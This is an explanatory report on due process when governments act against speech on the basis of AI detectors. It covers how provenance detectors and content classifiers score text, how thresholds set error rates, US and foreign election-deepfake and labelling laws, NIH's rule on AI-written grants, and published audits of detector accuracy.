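# Due process when governments act against speech on the strength of AI detectors

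## What AI detectors measure and how a flag leads to state action

An AI detector is a program that scores an item of speech, such as an essay, court filing, photograph, recording or social media post, and flags it when the score passes a set limit. Companies sell detectors to universities and publishers, and public authorities now use them as well. Germany's media regulators run one that scans more than 10,000 public websites and profiles a day. *Stop the Chill* (2026), a brief from the policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that US government agencies increasingly use AI tools to monitor the social media accounts of protesters, students and journalists.

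A flag is the detector's yes-or-no output. An official may respond to it with a state measure, which here means any act that burdens the speaker. A court in Colombia rejected a filing after a detector scored it as machine-written. US officials cancelled humanities grants after ChatGPT sorted the project descriptions. The US State Department has revoked student visas in a programme that, according to press reports, uses AI to search social media for support of Hamas. Police have arrested American schoolchildren over messages that monitoring software flagged. German media regulators can order a website to take a page down.

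Due process is the state's duty to give a person notice, a fair chance to answer and an unbiased decision before or soon after it takes something from them. The US Constitution forbids government to take life, liberty or property without it, and European law gives similar protection under other names, such as the right to a fair hearing. Because the duty binds the state, a public university in the United States owes it to its students, but a private one generally does not. Relying on a detector can undermine each part of due process. Someone told only that "the system" flagged a post has no reasons or evidence to respond to, and an official who simply adopts the score has not decided the case themselves.

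### Two kinds of detector

Provenance detectors, such as Turnitin, GPTZero and Pangram, estimate whether AI made an item. Teachers and editors use these three on essays and articles. A content classifier sorts speech by what it says, for example as a threat or as support for a banned group. The German tool, KIVI, is a content classifier. According to the Media Authority of North Rhine-Westphalia's *How We Use Artificial Intelligence to Combat Hate Speech*, KIVI searches public pages for possible violations of the law and indicates a likely category, such as hate speech, depictions of violence or pornography, before a staff member opens the item.

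Some detectors address a question of fact, such as whether a student wrote an essay or pasted it from ChatGPT, which has an answer even if nobody was watching. Others address a legal judgement, such as whether a post incites hatred, on which two careful lawyers may disagree. Both kinds create much the same problem for the speaker, because a program gives the speech a score, somebody picks a cut-off, and some innocent people are flagged.

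### How a text becomes a score

Text detectors rely on four main methods, and some tools combine them. The oldest looks at how predictable the words are. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, assigns a probability to each possible next word given the words before it. "Paris" gets a high probability after "the capital of France is", and "turnip" a very low one. Perplexity condenses these probabilities into one number for a text of n words:

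perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(word | the words before it) )

If a language model gave every word in a text a probability of one in ten, the text's perplexity would be 10. Machine text tends to have low perplexity because language models favour likely words, and *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) found this pattern in modern models' output. But people write predictable prose too, especially in technical fields or in a second language. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022, before AI assistance was common. Log-rank, a detector based on word predictability, flagged nearly all of them.

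A second method compares likelihoods. DetectGPT makes slightly altered copies of a text and uses a language model to estimate the probability of each version. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) explains that if the original is more probable than the copies, this is an indication of machine origin. The idea is that a model chooses wording it rates as probable, so most changes make the text less probable, while changes to a human sentence can raise or lower its probability. Binoculars uses two models. According to *CrisisFake* (2026), a test of detectors on posts about disasters, it divides the text's perplexity under one model by a cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable one model's predictions are under the other. A low ratio points to a machine. The division corrects for topics on which almost any text would have high perplexity. On the manuscripts that Park and colleagues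 used, Binoculars flagged 0.0%, while Fast-DetectGPT, a faster relative of DetectGPT, flagged about 25%.

Trained classifiers learn to distinguish text labelled human from text labelled AI. Pangram works this way, and its makers add hard-to-classify examples to the training material. The method needs no theory of how machines write, but the classifier will use any difference between the two sets of text, relevant or not. Language models tend to give longer answers than people do, so Baidya and colleagues matched each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its word count. Otherwise, a classifier could have done well just by counting words.

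The last method is to ask a large language model. *CrisisFake* prompted a model to decide, from the text alone, whether a post was primarily human-written or AI-generated. The score was the probability the model gave to the answer "AI" as a share of the combined probability of "AI" and "HUMAN". This method is convenient but comparatively weak for provenance. In tests by Baidya and colleagues, the best prompted model ranked a machine text above a human one about 91% of the time, against at least 99% for trained classifiers on material like their training data. Still, anyone with a chatbot account can build a detector like this for any category they can put into words, including categories of political speech.

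Content classifiers use the same methods and some cruder ones. KIVI searches by keyword and sends images to Amazon's recognition service, Rekognition, according to the government's answer in the Thüringer Landtag's *Thüringer Landesmedienanstalt und Nutzung von KIVI* (2026).

### What the threshold does

In a made-up example, a provenance detector scores ten essays between 0 and 1. The five human essays get 0.05, 0.15, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85, and the five machine essays get 0.30, 0.65, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97. This overlap between human and machine scores is typical of weaker detectors. The threshold is the score above which the program flags an essay. The false positive rate is the share of human essays that it flags, and the detection rate is the share of machine essays that it flags.

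| Threshold | Human essays flagged | Machine essays flagged | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.95 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0% | 20% |

At a threshold of 0.95, the detector flags none of the human writers and misses four of the five machine-written essays. The detector is the same in every row, and the results differ only because someone changed the threshold.

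Commercial detectors show the same trade-off on a smaller scale. When Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, raised the threshold of Originality.ai from 0.1 to 0.9, its false positive rate fell from 0.27% to 0.11%, while the share of Claude Opus 4 passages it missed rose from 30% to 42%. They also found that the best threshold varies by product. For news articles, the threshold that best separated human from machine text was about 0.98 for GPTZero and 0.24 for Pangram. A regulation that required flagging anything above 0.9 would therefore set a different standard depending on which detector an agency bought. Jabarian and Imas suggest choosing a maximum false positive rate, such as 0.5%, and then adjusting the detector to stay below it on the relevant kind of text.

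Published accuracy figures also depend on the choice of threshold. *READER* (2026) compares a new detector with 15 existing ones. For each existing detector, it used the threshold that maximised accuracy on the test texts, which favoured those detectors. An agency cannot choose a threshold this way because it does not know in advance which texts are AI-generated.

There is also a limit that better software cannot remove. In *Who Wrote This?* (2026), Santiago Schnell, a mathematical scientist, sets out the standard result. If human and machine texts are equally common, the lowest average error that any detector can reach is

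½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of writing are. It is 0 when they are statistically identical and 1 when no text could have come from both. At a TV of 0.9, even an ideal detector is wrong 5% of the time. Longer texts can help, since they may contain more evidence. So can a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that the maker of a model builds into its output, because it pushes machine text further away from human text.

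### Why "98% AI" is not a 98% chance that the author used AI

Schnell imagines an instructor who pastes a student's essay into a detector and gets back "98% AI-generated". The makers of detectors do not agree on what this percentage means, and it may not be a probability, though most people would read it as a 98% chance that the student used AI.

The percentage an AI detector reports means different things in different products. In Turnitin's *AI writing detection in the Similarity Report*, it is the amount of qualifying prose in the document that the model identifies as likely AI-generated. In GPTZero's *How to Understand Your AI Scan Results*, it is the model's probability for the document as a whole, and the company warns that "6% AI" does not mean that 6% of the text came from AI. Gillham's *Is That Text AI or Not*, written by the founder of Originality.ai, calls that product's score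 both the percentage of AI involvement and a confidence. Winston AI calls its score a probability but explains "90% AI" as text that is 90% similar to AI writing. For a language model that answers a question, as in *CrisisFake*, 98% would mean that the model assigned 49 times as much probability to the word "AI" as to the word "HUMAN".

A score meant as a probability is one only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about 98 in 100 documents with a score near 98% turn out to be AI-made. GPTZero describes this as the ideal scenario. Calibration also depends on the mix of texts used to establish it. The test collections that Baidya and colleagues built are half human and half machine by design, and Schnell points out that a detector calibrated on such a mix need not give correct probabilities in a classroom where AI essays are much rarer or much more common. Correcting for this requires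 the base rate, the share of all screened items that belong to the target category, which can't be determined from the essay itself. The rarer AI writing is in a group, the larger the share of flags that fall on honest writers.

A 98% score, even if perfectly calibrated, describes only the text. Schnell separates the steps between that score and an accusation: the text resembles machine output, a machine produced it, this particular person used the machine, and in doing so they broke a rule. Each step needs its own evidence. A student may have used a grammar tool that the course allowed, or an assistant may have drafted the passage without the named author's knowledge. Detectors can provide evidence of the resemblance and, if someone has validated them on the right kind of text, of the machine origin. The other steps need corroboration, which is evidence for the same conclusion from a source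 other than a detector, such as draft histories, notes or a conversation in which the writer explains the argument.

### From scan to measure

A case normally passes through five stages: a scan, a flag, a review, a measure and an appeal. An error can enter or come to light at any stage. KIVI is a useful example because its operators have described their procedure in some detail.

Errors begin before any post is scored, when the agency decides what to scan, which words to search for and where to set the threshold. The obvious safeguard is to run the detector on innocent speech of the same kind and count the flags, but outsiders cannot easily do this for KIVI. In the Berlin government's reply to a parliamentary question, Eschricht's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Telemedienaufsicht* (2026), the regulator for Berlin and Brandenburg said that it keeps its keyword lists private so that website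 operators cannot adapt to them. That is a fair reason, but the secrecy also prevents speakers from finding out which word set off the search.

Detector makers can withhold less reliable results. Turnitin shows no percentage when its model marks between 1% and 19% of a document as AI-written, because its own testing found more false positives in that range, and it does not score texts of fewer than 300 words.

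KIVI's operators emphasize human review. Trained staff check every suspected violation and send confirmed cases to the legal team, and only then does the authority take further steps. The Thuringian government stresses that the tool makes no legal assessment and triggers no automated decision. The detector company Turnitin similarly tells instructors not to use its model as the sole basis for action against a student, and GPTZero gives much the same advice.

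How well a reviewer can catch a detector's errors depends on the kind of detector. Someone who checks a flag for hate speech can open the post, read it in context and compare it with the statute. Someone who checks an essay flagged as AI-written has only the text that the detector had. Unless they get drafts or talk to the writer, they are mostly guessing, and the detector's score will probably influence the guess.

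It is hard to tell how often KIVI's reviewers overturn a flag. North Rhine-Westphalia's media authority (Landesanstalt für Medien NRW, 2022) gave the tool a "hit rate" of 50% without defining the term. If it means that half the flags were right, staff were discarding the other half. If it means that the tool found half of all violations, it does not measure how many flags were wrong. *Landesmedienanstalten durchsuchen Internet mit KI-Tool und leiten Ergebnisse an den Verfassungsschutz weiter* (Wagner, 2026), a question from a state legislator of the right-wing AfD party, cites press reports of about 130,840 potential violations flagged since then. But the regulator for Berlin and Brandenburg told Eschricht that it keeps no breakdown of how many flagged items its staff confirmed or passed to the police.

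Notice before the government acts lets the speaker supply what the reviewer lacked, such as earlier drafts or the fact that a threatening line was a song lyric. An arrest usually comes before the speaker has that chance, so the review that precedes it has to be better. An appeal afterward helps only people who know there is something to appeal, and it works poorly if the person hearing it cannot see the detector's score, threshold and error rates.

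Mistakes that survive review can also feed back into the detector. KIVI's operators return unconfirmed cases to the tool so that it can learn from its errors. According to the Thuringian government, images and texts from closed proceedings may also serve as training material. If staff wrongly confirmed a harmless post and its author never appealed, the post could then become a training example of a violation.

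## Deciding what a flag could prove under the law

An official who wants to act on a flag needs a legal ground, and most legal grounds have several elements that must all be met before the rule applies. When an American politician sues for defamation, the elements include a false statement of fact, publication to other people, and a speaker who knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that risk. None of the elements concerns who or what drafted the statement, and the same is true of threats, fraud and incitement. A pamphlet written by ChatGPT is as lawful as the same pamphlet written by a volunteer, so a flag usually doesn't prove a violation even when it correctly identifies AI-written text.

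Legislators and agencies have written some rules under which an item's origin does matter, covering election deepfakes (realistic fabricated recordings or images of real people), labels for AI content and AI-written grant applications. If AI output did not count as speech under the US Constitution, a government could restrict it merely for being AI output, and a flag would have far more legal significance.

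### Whether AI output is protected speech

Several American legal scholars argue that AI output is not protected speech. Branum (2026) describes three versions of the argument in *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?* Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy reason that speakers know what they are saying, whereas nobody knows a model's words until it has produced them. Peter Salib holds that the output is not the protected speech of the model, the developer or the user. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that a model has no intent to communicate. The argument's practical appeal is that a state could regulate chatbots for safety or fraud without having to defend each rule as a restriction on speech.

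Courts have barely begun to consider whether AI output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the death of a 14-year-old who had spent months talking to an AI character, Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the character's output is speech. But she let the company invoke its users' right to receive that output. The parties settled in January 2026, leaving the question open.

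The free-speech group FIRE filed a brief in that case for the other side. FIRE's *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* treats AI as a medium, and the engineers and users behind it as people practising a craft much as writers and directors do. Its example is a letter in which Missouri's attorney general threatened to investigate OpenAI because ChatGPT had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. FIRE argues that if AI output had no protection, officials could dictate the answer. That is a good reason to worry about pressure on developers, but it has less bearing on an ordinary person who posts a machine-written paragraph under their own name.

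For that person, the key issue is adoption, the legal term for knowingly presenting words as one's own. The scholars who deny protection to raw output all make protection depend on human involvement, though they disagree about how much is needed. Branum, who works on free expression at the Center for Democracy & Technology, imagines a state that requires a label on machine-generated election messages but exempts those that a person wrote or adopted. A campaign volunteer gives an AI agent a single instruction, to promote a candidate, and weeks later the agent is drafting and posting by itself. A text detector might flag the phrasing. The signed editing history that some tools attach to a file might confirm that AI was involved. A personhood credential, which certifies that an account belongs to a real and unique human, might confirm who controls the account. None of this would establish that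 a person adopted that particular post.

The result would then depend on the legal default. If the law presumes that a doubtful post is human speech, the government must prove that nobody adopted it, which it can rarely do from the words alone. If the law presumes the opposite, speakers must produce drafts, chat logs or identity documents to get protection they would otherwise have automatically. That is a heavy burden for an anonymous critic. The US Supreme Court protected anonymous leaflets in *Talley v. California* and *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission*. Identity checks also carry risks. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach may have exposed about 70,000 images of government IDs.

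Courts might still uphold a proof-of-humanity check. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes adults prove their age before viewing sexual websites. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the burden on adults was incidental to keeping minors out. Branum expects that a state could likewise describe the burden of proving humanity as incidental to regulating unprotected machine output.

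Her evidence against detectors is partly dated. She cites OpenAI's withdrawal of its classifier in 2023, but two years later Jabarian and Imas measured false positive rates well under 1% for a commercial product. Even a perfect detector would not defeat her argument, though, because it would show only that a model produced the wording, not whether someone had chosen, edited or endorsed it. She also concedes that an agency with subpoena power can get the logs and testimony in a single case. Her objection is therefore strongest against sorting speech in bulk. Until a higher court rules, an American official has no safe basis for treating flagged text as unprotected.

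### Election deepfakes

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her a "diversity hire". He labelled the video as parody, according to his lawyers' case page, Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced it and in September signed two laws against such material. Kohls sued within minutes. Nobody in the case disputed that AI had made the voice, so a detector could not have settled any of the questions the parties were fighting over.

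One of the laws, AB 2839, applied to people who distributed deceptive election content. It covered recordings that a reasonable person would take as authentic, that showed a candidate doing or saying something that never happened, and that were reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of winning. Parallel rules covered officials and voting equipment, and satire had to carry a disclaimer. No agency had to run a detector, because anyone who received the content could sue, even if the defendant had only reposted it.

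In August 2025, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down California's law on political deepfakes in *Kohls v. Bonta*. He accepted that these deepfakes threaten elections and that the state had a compelling interest in regulating them. The evidence included robocalls in a fake Joe Biden voice that told New Hampshire voters to stay home. But the law punished only fakes that hurt a candidate, not ones that flattered one, and California had not shown that narrower measures would fail. He suggested limiting the law to false statements about when and how to vote, or to lies that actually intimidate voters. He also found the law too vague.

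The companion law, AB 2655, required large online platforms to use "state-of-the-art techniques" to find and remove materially deceptive content about candidates and officials that users reported in the 120 days before an election. *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) lists what a platform had to establish: that the item would pass as authentic, that the person had not done or said the thing shown, that harm was reasonably likely, and that the item was neither satire nor parody. The platform had 36 hours to answer a report and 72 hours to remove the item. Candidates and state lawyers could sue a platform that left something up, but the law did not let anyone sue over a wrongful removal.

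X is an interested party, and its brief stresses every difficulty. But some evidence of these difficulties comes from the state's side. A California Assembly committee warned in 2024 that platforms would have to determine whether obscure local candidates, as well as famous ones, had really said the words. At a hearing on AB 2839, which has a nearly identical definition, the state's lawyers would not take a firm position on whether Kohls's video counted as materially deceptive.

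X's examples also show that whether a video is AI-generated doesn't determine whether it is deceptive. In August 2024, an account supporting Harris posted a five-second clip of JD Vance that stopped just before he reversed the meaning of his sentence. The clip was misleading, but even a perfect provenance detector would not flag it, because every word was genuine. The same detector would flag a 2023 Republican video about a second Biden term because its scenes were AI-generated, even though a caption disclosed this.

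Judge Mendez also struck down AB 2655, ruling that Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts, overrides it. California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in September 2025, and both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026.

Minnesota's law has fared better so far. It defines a deepfake by whether a reasonable person would believe that the depicted individual really spoke or acted that way. *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, gives the text as enacted in 2023. It made it a crime to distribute a deepfake within 90 days before an election without the depicted person's consent, if the distributor knew or should have known that it was a deepfake. The distributor must also intend to injure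 a candidate or influence the result.

Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, asked a court to suspend the law. The court refused, and in February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for that region, upheld the refusal, in Franson's case because she had waited 16 months after the law passed. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported that the state can keep enforcing the law during the lawsuit. The ruling is about urgency and does not settle whether the law is constitutional. In March, the challengers asked the full court to rehear the case.

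X brought its own challenge to Minnesota's deepfake law. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that Judge Laura Provinzino found no evidence that X had ever spread deepfakes with the specific intent to harm a candidate or sway an election, so the company lacked standing to raise its Section 230 claim. Because the crime requires that intent, a platform does not commit it merely by finding a deepfake and leaving it up. X amended its complaint, and Minnesota asked the court to dismiss that too. Courts elsewhere have tended to rule against such laws. Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* reports that in September 2026 Susan Watters, a federal judge in Montana, ruled for a political committee accused of breaking a new election deepfake law.

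South Korean law requires less proof. Since January 2024, the Public Official Election Act has banned campaigning in the 90 days before a vote with AI-made sounds, images or videos that are hard to distinguish from reality. Prosecutors need not show that anyone was deceived or harmed, and labelling the material as AI-made is no defence. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison. The National Election Commission looks for violations itself, using staff and detection software, and can demand deletion. Because prosecutors have little else to prove, a correct flag for AI-made material comes much closer to establishing the offence, so a wrong flag is also more dangerous.

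Singapore's 2024 law on digitally manipulated election advertising uses evidence that software cannot supply, the candidate's own declaration. From the formal start of an election until polls close, the law bans realistic, digitally made or altered election advertising that shows candidates saying or doing things they did not, even if it flatters them. A candidate who complains must declare that the depiction is false. Candidates are hardly neutral witnesses, but they know whether they gave a speech, and one who lies in the declaration commits an offence and can lose their seat. The Returning Officer, who runs the election, can then order removal, and a social media company that refuses faces a fine of up to S$1 million.

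### Labelling duties in China and India

Under a labelling rule, a government has little to prove beyond the item's origin. China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect in September 2025 and cover text, images, audio and video. Companies that generate content must attach a visible label and a hidden one in the metadata, the descriptive data stored with a file. Platforms then label what users upload according to the strength of the evidence. If the metadata identify the item as AI-made, the platform labels it as AI-generated. If they do not, but the user declares AI use, the label is "possibly" AI-generated. If there is neither identifying metadata nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of generation, it may mark the item as "suspected".

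Only the "suspected" label can rest on a detector alone, and readers can at least see from the wording that it is a guess. But the label still burdens the speaker. A photographer whose real picture of a flood is labeled this way loses much of what made the picture worth posting, and the Measures set no limit on how often a platform may make this mistake.

India's amended information technology rules, in force since 20 February 2026, give a detector's result more legal force. They cover realistic audio, images and video, but not plain text. Large social media companies must ask users to declare whether an upload is synthetic and must use technical means, including automated tools, to check the answer. If either the declaration or the check indicates synthetic content, the company must label it. A false positive can therefore override a user's truthful "no", and the rules provide no label for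 uncertain cases. A company that knowingly lets unlabelled synthetic material through risks losing its legal immunity for users' posts, but faces no comparable penalty for labelling too much.

### The NIH rule on AI-written applications

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, acts on AI origin in a different setting, when it decides whether to consider a grant application. After some researchers used AI tools to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round, NIH (2025) announced that it would not regard an application as the applicant's original ideas if the application, or any section of it, was "substantially developed by AI". The notice took effect in September 2025. NIH runs the detection itself and promises to use "the latest technology". If it finds AI use after an award, it may refer the case to the Office of Research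 Integrity and at the same time disallow costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or end the grant.

The word "developed" makes the rule about where ideas come from, but a text detector measures wording. A scientist who thinks up an experiment and has a chatbot polish the English may well be flagged, while one who takes the whole idea from a chatbot and writes it up in their own words probably will not. NIH permits AI help in "limited aspects", and NIH (2026), a set of reminders from May, lists editing and polishing text among the things researchers can do where institutional and funder policies allow it. So a flag may be correct about the text even if the applicant followed the rule. The notice does not define "substantially", name a detector or threshold, or explain how applicants can contest a flag.

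A finding of misconduct requires more. NIH's reminders describe misconduct as intentional, knowing or reckless use of AI in a way that departs from accepted research practice, such as inventing data or presenting non-existent references as real. A reviewer can check for these directly. A made-up citation is far better evidence than a high AI score, because anyone can look for the paper and fail to find it.

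NIH's companion limit of six applications per investigator per year addresses the volume of applications without a detector. NIH only has to count them, and an applicant can check the count. According to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), only 1.3% of applicants exceeded six in 2024. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* reminds the university's researchers that the AI rule remains in effect.

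### What a content score cannot establish

A content classifier's flag falls short of what the law requires mostly because it doesn't show the speaker's state of mind. The leading American case is *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, and when she blocked him he made new accounts. Colorado convicted him because a reasonable person would have found the messages threatening. The Supreme Court set the conviction aside, holding that to punish a true threat, meaning a serious expression of intent to commit violence, the state must also prove that the speaker had some awareness of how the words would come across. Recklessness is enough, which means the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would view the message as threatening violence.

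The Court reasoned that people who fear punishment for an innocent mistake will also hold back lawful speech. A classifier that flags threatening language applies roughly the standard the Court found insufficient, because it responds to how words usually sound. Its score is at best some evidence that a reasonable person would find the words threatening, and evidence of the speaker's awareness has to come from elsewhere. In Counterman's case, the singer repeatedly blocked him, which was a strong hint that she didn't want to hear from him, and a program that scored each post separately would not have taken that into account. Some of the messages were banal, such as an offer to pick something up at the store, but they were frightening as part of a series from a stranger who seemed to be watching her.

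Context can also make an alarming message harmless. When police in Tennessee arrested a student over a flagged message, her family said she had been joking. A language model given the whole thread will catch more irony than a keyword list, but the thread may leave out the context that matters. Two teenagers may type the same sentence with opposite meanings because of something that happened at lunch.

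American law protects independent praise of a terrorist organisation unless it crosses into something like incitement or coordinated help. Immigration law goes further and makes a non-citizen inadmissible for endorsing or espousing terrorist activity, but it still requires endorsement of the violence. Reporters quote Hamas statements, historians reproduce them and critics repeat them with contempt. A classifier trained on such phrases may give all of these posts high scores, and someone who reads Arabic and knows the account may need a minute to tell them apart.

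For a similar reason, a program that has only the post cannot determine whether it is true. A post that accuses a mayor of taking bribes reads the same whether or not the mayor took them.

### Three flags matched to three grounds

Suppose three flags reach three officials. The scores are invented, and each detector is right about what it measures.

| Flag | Legal ground | What the flag supports | What it leaves unproved |
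|---|---|---|---|
| A video has a candidate for sheriff admitting to bribes; the voice scores 0.97 as synthetic | Minnesota's election deepfake crime | A machine produced the voice | That she never said it, that viewers would believe it, that she did not consent, and what the poster knew and intended |
| A grant application scores 91% AI | NIH's bar on applications substantially developed by AI | Software produced much of the wording | Where the ideas came from and, for misconduct, at least recklessness |
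| A message to a councillor, "You'll get what's coming on Friday", scores 0.94 as a threat | Criminal threat under *Counterman* | The words resemble threats | That they meant violence in context, and that the sender was aware of that risk |

In the sheriff's case, the synthetic voice might be reading out her real court testimony, in which case the flag is correct and the depiction may be true. An investigator would start by asking her and checking the record. Suppose the investigator is 95% sure that the voice is synthetic, 80% sure that viewers would take the video as real, and 60% sure that the poster meant to influence the vote. If these are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.60, or about 46%. A flawless detector would raise it only to 48%. More spending on detection would therefore barely change the case, while evidence about the poster's purpose could decide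 it.

The grant officer can ask for dated notes and pilot data, and ask the team why it chose this experiment. An applicant who came up with the idea can usually provide all of this, and if they used AI to tidy the prose, they can say so without admitting a breach.

The message to the councillor is the most urgent, because somebody may get hurt while the official deliberates. The flag is a good reason to read the thread at once. If Friday is the day of a recall election and the sender has been handing out leaflets, the official can close the matter. If he has written forty times since she asked him to stop, and last week described her car, the police have grounds to visit him that day, and those earlier messages would be the evidence for a charge.

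## Measuring a detector's error rates

In the three examples above, each detector was right about what it measured. Officials can't assume this of every detector, even one with a good reputation, because an error rate applies only to one version of a detector, at one threshold, on one kind of speech. The same program may be nearly faultless on news articles and unreliable on forty-word posts.

The false positive rate matters most to an innocent speaker, and it is the easier rate to measure. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so almost any older text can safely be treated as human-written. A tester can run a few thousand of these texts through the detector and count each flag as a false positive. To measure the detection rate, testers need texts they know a machine wrote. They usually have to generate these themselves, with models and instructions that may not match what people use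 in practice.

### Testing a detector before relying on it

Suppose a state scholarship office wants to screen application essays of about 400 words. The best test material is probably the essays in its archive from before ChatGPT existed. They match the new essays in genre and length and come from similar applicants. The office should test the exact version of the detector it plans to use and count as a flag any result that would lead it to act.

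To choose a threshold, the office can first set what Jabarian and Imas call a policy cap, the highest acceptable false positive rate. With 2,000 archived essays and a cap of 0.5%, the office puts the threshold at the eleventh-highest score, so that ten essays, or 0.5%, score above it. The office then runs AI-written essays through the detector at that threshold and counts how many it catches. If it catches few, the detector is no use for this job, because the office could catch more only by accusing more honest applicants.

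A threshold fitted to one batch of essays will look slightly better on that batch than on new ones, so the office should hold back a second batch to test it. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, did this with nine academic and open-source detectors, setting each threshold to flag 1% of one half of their human texts. On the other half, the detectors together flagged 1.1% in one collection of texts and 0.9% in another.

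That worked because both halves held the same kind of writing. A threshold chosen elsewhere can fail badly. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested detectors on Kazakh texts, and one that anyone can download flagged 81.4% of the human passages. Two other models generally ranked machine passages above human ones, but at the default threshold of 0.5 they flagged between 7.6% and 10.3% of human writing that was not in their training data.

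The office also needs to count people as well as essays, since an applicant sends several and one flag may be enough to sink them. If the detector wrongly flags a share p of essays, and the errors fall at random, the chance that it flags at least one of a person's k essays is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays, a person who submits five has a 4.9% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. For forty essays, which a student may easily write during a degree, the chance is 33%. These figures assume that errors are independent, but some people's style may trigger the detector repeatedly. Fewer people would then be affected, but each of them more often, so it is safer to count the applicants in the archive who were wrongly flagged at least once than to calculate the number from the error rate.

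Pre-2022 text can't serve as a set of examples known to be harmless for testing a content classifier, because people were writing threats long before ChatGPT. The tester has to draw a random sample from the posts the agency scans and have several trained people label each one without seeing the detector's score. If the labelers often disagree about what counts as a threat, the error rate will be as uncertain as their labels.

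### What audits of text detectors found

Jabarian and Imas, of the University of Chicago, collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four AI models then each wrote a counterpart of similar length to every passage. The audit compared three commercial detectors with RoBERTa, a free detector trained on the output of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The following table gives the results at a threshold of 0.5, with the range across the four AI models in the last column.

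| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.00% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0.11% | 2.7% to 37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 95.03% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

Opinions of detectors formed in 2023, the year OpenAI withdrew its own, are out of date. GPTZero's 0.71% is about 14 of 1,992 passages. When Jabarian and Imas set each product's threshold to its best value for each genre, none of the three commercial detectors flagged more than 1% of the human news articles, blog posts, novel excerpts or résumés. Pangram also missed 1% or less of the AI versions in those genres. An agency that uses a free detector from the internet may still get one like RoBERTa, which caught nearly all the AI text because it flagged nearly all text, human or AI.

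The detectors did worse on short texts. Of the Amazon reviews, which averaged about 80 words, GPTZero wrongly flagged 2.4%, Originality.ai 1.7% and Pangram 0.5%. Originality.ai gave no score for some passages of fewer than 50 words, the length of many social media posts. Pangram wrongly flagged 2.5% of the restaurant reviews of that length and GPTZero 3.3%, but these figures are rough because there were only 160 human passages that short across all genres.

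Under the policy cap method, only Pangram could keep false positives within 0.5% without losing much of its ability to catch AI text. GPTZero and Originality.ai did much better with a 1% cap than with the strictest ones. The results may make detectors look more accurate than they are, because the passages came from public datasets that a vendor could have used for training. The AI models in the audit are also well over a year old. Jabarian and Imas expect the figures to change and recommend routine public audits, like the stress tests regulators run on banks.

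In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) used the kind of archive that the scholarship office would want. They studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy between 2020 and 2025, each with at least five essays of roughly 250 to 500 words. The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so they treated the essays from 2020 to 2022 as human-written.

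GPTZero labels a document "AI", "mixed" or "human", with low, medium or high confidence. Pangram uses similar labels. The false positive rate depended heavily on which labels the researchers counted as AI. The ranges below cover all three years.

| What counts as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI" with high confidence | 0.1% to 0.3% | 0.5% to 1.4% |
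| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0% to 1.6% | 4.7% to 6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0% to 0.1% | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4% to 2.8% | 6.3% to 11.9% |

GPTZero's loosest rule produced about ten times as many errors per essay as its strictest. For applicants in 2020, the error rate was roughly one in 16 under the loosest rule and one in 140 under the strictest. A regulation that refers only to essays "flagged by GPTZero" leaves the choice of rule to whoever runs the software.

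The "mixed" label still has some value. In 2025 the loose rule flagged 53.7% of essays and the strict one 29.4%. Much of the gap probably comes from applicants who used AI for part of an essay, which the programme also prohibited. An official could reasonably ask an applicant about a "mixed" result, but the result is weak evidence for refusing the application.

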